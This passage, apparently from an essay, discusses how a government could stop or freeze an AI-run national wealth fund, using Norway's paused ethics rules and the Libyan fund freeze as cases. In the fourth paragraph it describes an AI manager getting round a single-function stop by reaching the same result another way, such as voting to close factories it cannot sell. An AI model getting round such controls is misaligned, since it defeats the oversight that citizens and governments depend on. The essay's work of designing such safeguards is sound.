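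A limit on trading speed would not prevent harm done through votes, because the manager could replace the directors of 1,000 companies without buying a share. The law would need a separate limit on how many directors the manager could replace in a year. The trading limit would also slow down repairs, since moving $1.2tn out of the wrong industries would take 20 months unless somebody could lift the limit.

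Norway has already tried stopping a single function of its wealth fund. On 4 November 2025 its parliament asked for a review of the fund's ethical rules, and three days later the Ministry of Finance announced temporary ones in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Until new rules are ready, Norges Bank, the central bank, may not exclude companies from the fund on ethical grounds. According to Bloomberg's *Norway Suspends Wealth Fund Ethics Rules to Shield Big Tech* (2025), the old rules could have forced the fund to sell Microsoft and Amazon because of their links with Israel's war in Gaza.

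During the pause, the fund kept voting, talking to companies and trading, and it earned 9.4% in the first half of 2026. The council that assesses companies' conduct also kept working, but it stopped publishing its assessments of risky companies (Council on Ethics, *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*), so the public lost a source of information. Nine months into the pause, former council member Cecilie Hellestveit said Norway had lost influence over ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*).

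Stopping one function doesn't prevent the manager from getting the same result another way. Norges Bank can still sell a company's shares for ordinary investment reasons. An AI manager that could not sell its steel companies might vote to close their factories instead. Regional stops have the same weakness, since a manager barred from investing in the north can move the north's dividends to the south.

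The government could also replace the manager's choices with a passive portfolio chosen in advance, as Maker's end state was. Norway's fund already stays close to the ministry's index, so it would need to trade little to make the switch. For the imaginary fund, the simplest choice would be to own 60% of every company. It would then not have to trade when prices changed, because it would still own 60% of a company that had doubled in value.

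A passive portfolio would miss shareholder votes, and it would need a rule for new companies and new shares. Buying 60% of every share issue would invite fraud, because a worthless company could sell overpriced shares to a buyer that could not refuse, so someone would have to judge which issues were genuine.

These stops cover some of one another's gaps. The speed limits could apply all the time. After an alarm, the government could freeze new decisions and let people handle the urgent ones, then move to the passive portfolio if the repair took too long.

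### How long a freeze stays harmless

The United Nations Security Council froze Libya's national investment fund in 2011 to stop Muammar al-Qadhafi's government from plundering it during a civil war. The government fell within months, but the freeze still covers at least half of the fund, which is worth about $70bn, according to International Crisis Group's *Frozen Billions* (2025).

The Libyan fund could not reinvest much of its money, so billions of dollars sat in cash and lost value to inflation. Cash that earns nothing loses about 29% of its purchasing power in 14 years if prices rise by 2.5% a year. Outside firms also kept charging fees agreed before 2011, although the freeze left them little to do.

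Over the years, Security Council members gave new reasons to continue the freeze. The fund's managers first needed time to find all its assets, then rival governments claimed the fund, and later members worried about corruption and the lack of elections. These concerns were serious, and the freeze may well have prevented theft, but nobody had set realistic conditions for ending it.

Even a small relaxation took a long time. In January 2025 the Council allowed the fund to reinvest some of its cash, but the fund needed guidance before it could use the permission. Almost a year later the guidance had not appeared, and a speaker at a Council meeting asked, "Who is responsible for this delay?" The United Nations' *Libya* page records that a committee issued the guidance on 6 July 2026.

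The imaginary fund would run into trouble much sooner, because its companies would have no other majority owner. The table gives rough estimates for a complete freeze, inferred from the duties described above.

| Length of freeze | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A day | Very little, unless a payment or contract falls due |
| A month | Citizens miss a payment, and a company in trouble may fail for lack of capital |
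| Four months | Borrowing becomes more expensive, and some companies change hands or cannot hold valid meetings |
| A year | Almost every company has missed an annual vote by its main owner, and uninvested cash has built up |
| Ten years or more | Inflation has reduced the value of the cash, and the original reason for the freeze may have disappeared |

The number of votes a manager misses during a freeze also depends on the time of year. Companies in Norway's fund hold more than two-thirds of their annual meetings between April and June. If the imaginary country had a similar calendar, its manager would miss most of the year's votes in a three-month freeze starting on 1 April, but few in one starting on 1 July.

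If the payments continued and people could vote and rescue companies, a freeze might stay fairly harmless for several months, perhaps a year. The 1914 freeze in the United States lasted four and a half months under easier conditions, and Norway has paused one function for more than a year. Neither case supports a longer estimate for a whole fund.

In October 2026, the committee reviewing the ethical rules for Norway's oil fund recommended that Norges Bank plan for and rehearse what it would do if a conflict turned into a war, according to NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). A fund that owned most of the economy would need similar rehearsals with the people who would replace its AI manager. It would also need a deadline for handing control to them, because a freeze that expired would return control to the AI.
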